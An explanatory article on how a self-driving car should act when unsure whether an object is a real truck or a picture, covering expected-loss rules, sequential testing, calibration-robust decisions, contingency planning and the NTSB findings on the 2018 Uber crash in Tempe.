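With these penalties, easing off is the best choice whenever the probability that the object is a truck is between 0.1 and 95 percent. That range includes 80 percent, where the object is probably a truck, and 4 percent, where it is probably a picture. The system can therefore choose a sensible action without first determining which it is.

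At some point, slowing gently can no longer avoid a real truck. If the car would then hit the truck at reduced speed, the penalty for slowing gently might rise from 2 to 300. If p is the probability that the truck is real, the average penalty is then $1 + 299p$ for slowing gently and $20 - 19p$ for braking hard. Braking hard is better when p is above 19/318, or about 6 percent, so the car should now brake hard at 80 percent.

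At a 4 percent chance of a truck, the car should still only ease off, but the average penalty has risen from 1.04 to 13. Many people would find a 4 percent chance of hitting a truck unacceptable, which means they would set the penalty for the collision higher than 300. If they set it above about 457, the car should brake hard by the same calculation. Either way, resolving the doubt earlier makes the average penalty much lower.

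### Stopping distance and the last moment to decide

The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. A car travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) needs 52 metres under hard braking (6 metres per second squared) and 156 metres under gentle braking (2 metres per second squared). If the system and the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 12.5 metres before it starts to slow.

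| Distance to a stationary truck | What the car can still do |
|---|---|
| More than 169 m | Stop by slowing gently |
| 65 to 169 m | Ease off first, then brake hard if necessary |
| Less than 65 m | Brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact |

Beyond 169 metres, a gentle stop is as safe as a hard one, so if the truck is real, easing off should have no greater loss than hard braking. With both losses set to 1, easing off is the better choice even when the truck is 99 percent likely to be real.

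In the middle range, easing off buys time. The table shows how long the system can wait before it must order hard braking, with the half-second delay included:

| Distance at first | If the car keeps its speed | If the car eases off at once |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 3.4 s | 7.2 s |
| 100 m | 1.4 s | 2.3 s |
| 80 m | 0.6 s | 1.0 s |

The extra time also improves the growth test, which works out an object's distance from how much its image grows. With the camera from the earlier example, a truck 100 metres away and a picture twice as wide at 200 metres both start at 42 pixels wide. If the car keeps its speed, the truck would be 64 pixels wide and the picture 51 at the last moment the car can decide. If the car eases off, they would be 93 and 57 pixels wide. The difference grows from 14 pixels to 35 because a slower car needs less room to stop, so it can get closer before it has to decide.

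A full stop is riskier when another vehicle is close behind. If the driver behind is following by one second and takes 1.5 seconds to react, a full stop uses up more than the whole gap between the vehicles. Easing off for two seconds uses up only 6 metres and prompts that driver to start slowing before any hard braking.

A car with rear sensors could account for a close follower in its decision. Suppose the follower adds 80 to the penalty for hard braking, whether or not the truck ahead is real. The late threshold for hard braking then rises from 6 to 31 percent. It rises because hard braking has become dangerous too, not because the truck ahead is any less dangerous. The car therefore has even more reason to slow down early.

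### Chow's rule for refusing to classify

The idea of a third option has a long history in pattern recognition. C.-K. Chow worked it out for character recognition in 1957 and returned to it in 1970, according to the references in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025). A wrong answer costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and refusing to answer costs some smaller amount $c$. As *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the best rule is to refuse whenever

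$$\max_k\, p_k < 1 - c$$

Choosing the most probable class fails with probability $1 - \max_k p_k$, so refusing to classify is better when this exceeds $c$, the penalty for refusing relative to the penalty for an error. Lowering $c$ leads to fewer errors but more refusals, a tradeoff that *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes.

With $c = 0.1$, the system would refuse to classify an object that is 80 percent likely to be a truck. But if a truck were only 4 percent likely, the system would classify the object as a picture, with 96 percent probability, and drive on. In the three-action table, driving on then has an expected loss of 40 instead of 1.04. Chow's basic rule fails here because it treats all wrong answers as equally bad. The table uses the same idea but assigns each mistake its own loss.

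*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are known exactly. If a detector wrongly scores a billboard 0.95 as a truck, the score passes the 0.9 threshold and the detector doesn't refuse to classify it. A machine that reads forms can pass a doubtful letter to a clerk, but a car keeps moving, so it has to respond to a refusal with an action such as slowing down. The potential harm from slowing down increases as the truck gets closer.

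### Wald's sequential test

Chow's rule treats each decision separately, but a car keeps receiving evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive measurements $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and stops once the product is large or small enough:

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{truck})}{P(x_i \mid \text{picture})}$$

If $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper limit $A$, the system decides on "truck". If it falls to a lower limit $B$, it decides on "picture". Otherwise it takes another measurement. Wald's approximate limits are

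$$A \approx \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of pictures that the system may mistake for trucks, and $\beta$ is the share of trucks it may mistake for pictures. If a designer sets $\alpha$ at 5 percent and $\beta$ at 0.1 percent, the limits are about 20 to 1 for a truck and 950 to 1 for a picture. When each measurement favours the correct reading by 4 to 1, the system needs three measurements to conclude that the object is a truck and five to conclude that it is a picture.

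*An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) explains that when measurements are independent and of the same kind, no test with the same error rates reaches a decision sooner on average than a likelihood-ratio test with two limits. Video images aren't independent, because consecutive images of a billboard share most of their errors. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that without independence, this test is generally not the best one.

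Wald's test also has no deadline. According to *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020), it is certain to end eventually if the two readings can be told apart, but it may end too late. If each independent measurement takes half a second, five take 2.5 seconds, while a car that starts easing off 100 metres from the object has only 2.3 seconds. The car could confirm a real truck in that time, but it would have to decide about a picture before the test was finished.

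A deadline alone may not encourage early decisions. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests that get the same reward for a detection at any time before a deadline. In one standard case, with normally distributed measurements, the best test always waits until the deadline so that it can use all the data. A car designed this way would leave every stop to the last moment and then brake hard. Its designers therefore need to account for the gentler stop that an early decision allows.

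The deadline can also move, for example when the car reaches a wet patch and needs more room to stop. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies decisions with a deadline at a random time. Under its general assumptions, the evidence needed for a decision doesn't have to rise or fall steadily and can jump, so designers can't assume that a threshold that falls smoothly with distance is best.

### Worst-case rules and unreliable probabilities

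A cautious designer might ignore $p$ and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. While there is still time, the worst outcomes are 20 for hard braking, 2 for easing off and 1,000 for continuing, so the car eases off. Later, the worst outcome for easing off is 300, so the car brakes hard.

This rule, known as minimax, needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive when they are doubtful. But it would make the car brake hard even when the chance of a real truck is one in 100,000, where the expected loss is about 20 for braking and 0.01 for continuing. A car that followed the rule strictly would keep stopping for objects it could not rule out completely.

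In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025), Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues look for rules between this extreme and full trust in the forecast. They identify the true probabilities that are compatible with what is known about the forecast's calibration, then choose the rule that does best in the worst of those cases. Better calibration leaves fewer such cases and brings the rule closer to trusting the forecast.

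A simplified version works for the billboard. Suppose the software reports 4 percent, but tests show that the true figure for objects of this kind could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent:

| Situation | Brake hard, worst average cost | Ease off, worst average cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left for hard braking | 19.8 | 1.15 | Ease off |
| Last moment | 19.8 | 45.9 | Brake hard |

An error in the probability matters most at the last moment, when the car has no time to act on a better estimate. The car should then brake hard even though the estimated 4 percent is below the 6 percent threshold, because the true figure may well be above it. Earlier, the error hardly matters, because easing off is the best action across the whole range.

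The designer could also minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best action for the true probability. Kiyani and colleagues mention earlier work by Rothblum and Yona that does this for yes-or-no decisions when the calibration error has a known limit. At the last moment in this example, regret could be as high as 28.7 for easing off and 15.8 for braking hard, so the car should again brake hard.

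Engineers don't need perfect calibration. Kiyani and colleagues prove that acting directly on the forecast is the best worst-case rule under a weaker condition called decision calibration. Roughly, this means the forecasts have to be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same action. If a car drove past a million objects without slowing, and their average $p$ was 0.05 percent, about 500 of them should have been real trucks in the path. If 5,000 were, the average loss from continuing was 5 per object, and easing off would have reduced it to about 1.

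Kiyani and colleagues also tested a worst-case rule on two datasets. It did better than acting directly on the forecast when the data changed in ways that preserved the calibration guarantee, and only slightly worse when the data did not change. Their tests did not involve driving, and a new kind of billboard could invalidate the guarantee. The range of 1 to 15 percent comes from test drives, and if those drives passed no pictures of trucks, neither end of the range is a reliable estimate at a billboard.

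### Plans that share a first action

A driving system usually plans several seconds ahead, so it can plan a first action that suits both readings, followed by a separate branch for each. It chooses a branch once it has learned more. *CoPlanner* (2025) defines this kind of plan, a contingency policy, by its first segment, which is the same for every plausible future. At the billboard, the car could ease off for a second, then either brake to a stop or return to its normal speed.

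The software optimises all the parts together:

$$\min_{u,\,a,\,b}\;\; p\,J_{\text{truck}}(u,a) + (1-p)\,J_{\text{picture}}(u,b)$$

Here $u$ is the shared first part, $a$ is the plan if the truck is real, $b$ is the plan if it is a picture, and $J$ is the penalty for the drive in each case. The software can also require that $u$ and $a$ avoid a collision however small the probability $p$ is. Then $p$ affects how early and how gently the car slows down, but the software can't choose a plan that would hit a real truck.

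Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, tested a planner of this kind in a simulator with many false obstacles, much like false radar detections. Over 30 minutes of driving, the car met about 900 possible obstacles, on average one every 17 metres. The simulated detector gave each one a probability of being real, and the truth emerged when the car got close. The cost combines acceleration, distance from the centre line and deviation from the desired speed:

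| Planner | 90% of obstacles false | 75% of obstacles false |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every obstacle as real | 0.95 | 1.79 |
| Branches after a shared first second | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| Knows in advance which are real | 0.35 | 1.01 |

The branching planner removed 65 percent of the avoidable cost in the first case and 74 percent in the second. It still avoided every real obstacle. Planning took 37 to 49 milliseconds, fast enough to update the plan ten times a second.

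In another test, the car drove past pedestrians who might step into the road. With 20 pedestrians per kilometre, 5 percent of whom crossed, the car averaged 10.7 metres per second when it used branching plans and 7.8 when it prepared to stop for everyone whose intention was unclear. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre and 25 percent crossing, branching made much less difference because the car usually had to stop for someone anyway.

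These results are encouraging, but the planner had reliable probabilities and a complete list of possibilities. A planner with only "truck" and "picture" on its list won't prepare for a fallen sign. The planner also assumes that the ambiguity will resolve after one second. Phiquepal and Toussaint point out that it can't choose an action to learn more, such as moving closer for a better view. It slows down at a billboard only because slowing down suits both branches of the plan. Frequent replanning makes up for some of these limitations.

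If the branch comes too early, the car may commit to the wrong plan. If it comes after the end of the planned period, the car has to use a single plan for both readings, according to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates the latest time at which both branches are still possible. The 2.3 seconds in the 100-metre example are the same kind of limit.

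### Early slowing compared with an emergency stop

Some systems leave caution to a safety filter, a separate program that overrides the planner if its path could lead to a collision. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) show why this can work badly by simulating a car approaching the top of a hill at about 50 km/h. Near the top, the car could see only 15 metres ahead, and a stationary vehicle might be hidden beyond that.

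A planner that ignored the area hidden beyond the hilltop could not stop in time for a vehicle there. With a safety filter added, the car drove normally for two seconds and then made an emergency stop, whether or not anything was there. If the road was clear, it sped up again until the filter intervened again. Nyberg and colleagues' own planner accepted a path only if the car could always stop safely from the end of it. With this planner, the car slowed before the hilltop, needed no emergency braking on a clear road, and still stopped in time for the hidden vehicle.

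The same approach should help at a billboard. A filter that does nothing until the last moment and then reacts to "truck, 95 percent" would cause the kind of stop that led to the L9 crash. However, Nyberg and colleagues assume the car correctly recognises everything it can see. To use their method here, a designer would have to treat the truck's apparent location as possibly occupied, like the road behind a hill, until the sensors show otherwise.

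### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, and it was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software made of her:

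| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
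| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. More importantly, it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the class changed, so despite several seconds of measurements of something moving across the road, it kept starting again as if the object were new. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the class also determined the object's assumed goal. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary, so it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

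At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system planned to steer around the object. Three tenths of a second later it could no longer do so, and it detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

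After the one-second delay, the system still did not brake hard. Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the software braked that hard only if doing so would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded a warning and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a video on a phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting. NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, among other factors. Uber had relied on operators as its main protection in emergencies but had not supervised them properly. It had also switched off Volvo's AEB while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's later simulations,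 which assumed ideal sensors, AEB avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others.

Uber had some reason to fear false braking. In roughly the 18 months before the crash, its cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. But delaying braking at the last moment is a very dangerous way to prevent false alarms, because at 43 mph the car travelled about 19 metres during the one-second delay.

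### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber's revised software kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on, and let its own system brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe.

It also let braking build up faster. Under the old limit of 5 metres per second cubed, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds left before impact. Under the new limit of 20, it takes 0.35 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact under the new limit would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to about 23 mph.

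Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software. The company reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, using software written after the crash, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle the next unexpected situation.

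According to the NTSB, Uber saw no increase in false hard braking after it removed the delay. That is reassuring, but Uber had also changed many other things and was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs much less room to stop, so the system can gather more evidence before braking.

Easing off early could have helped even with the original classification errors. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the woman had just entered the next lane and the car was about 74 metres away. If the car had begun to slow at 2 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it could have waited to brake harder until the software found an object fully in its path, 2.7 seconds later. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from then on would still have stopped it about 2 metres short of her. This is a rough estimate with a small margin.

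The software didn't need the right class to justify slowing down, because it should slow for a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown solid object moving into the lane. If a system gives these classes probabilities of 40, 30 and 25 percent, the chance that something solid is there is 95 percent, even though no single class reaches half. The class still helps predict where an object will go next, but the system should respond to a solid object in or near the path before it settles on a class.

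### A procedure for the car

These results suggest the following order of steps. The percentages come from the illustrative costs and would differ in a real car.

1. **Estimate the probability of a solid object in the path.** Add up the probabilities of all solid classes and keep the tracking history when the class changes. In Tempe, the software lost the object's movement each time it changed its mind about the class.
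2. **Work out the last moment for hard braking.** Include the car's speed, the road surface and the response delay. This is the deadline that Wald's test lacks.
3. **Ease off while there is still time, unless the probability is below about 0.1 percent.** This is cheap under both readings, and it remains a good choice when the probability is quite inaccurate. Hard braking at this stage makes sense only if a truck is almost certain and too close for a gentle stop.
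4. **Use the extra time for measurements that separate the readings.** The growth of the image, the height above the road and any visible road underneath can all do this. Another class score from the same camera adds very little. If a further independent cue favours the picture by 50 to 1, the 4 percent falls to about 0.08 percent and the car can return to its normal speed.
5. **Decide at the last moment at the latest.** Brake hard if the probability could plausibly be above the threshold, which is about 6 percent with no one close behind. Recalculate the threshold if another vehicle is following closely.
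6. **Brake even if it is too late to avoid the collision.** With a half-second delay, a car that starts braking 40 metres from a truck hits it at 62 km/h instead of 90, with less than half the energy.
7. **Check the results separately for each action.** Among the objects that cars drove past without slowing, engineers should count how many were solid and in the path. If there were more than the software predicted, its probabilities are too low in the cases where an error is most dangerous.
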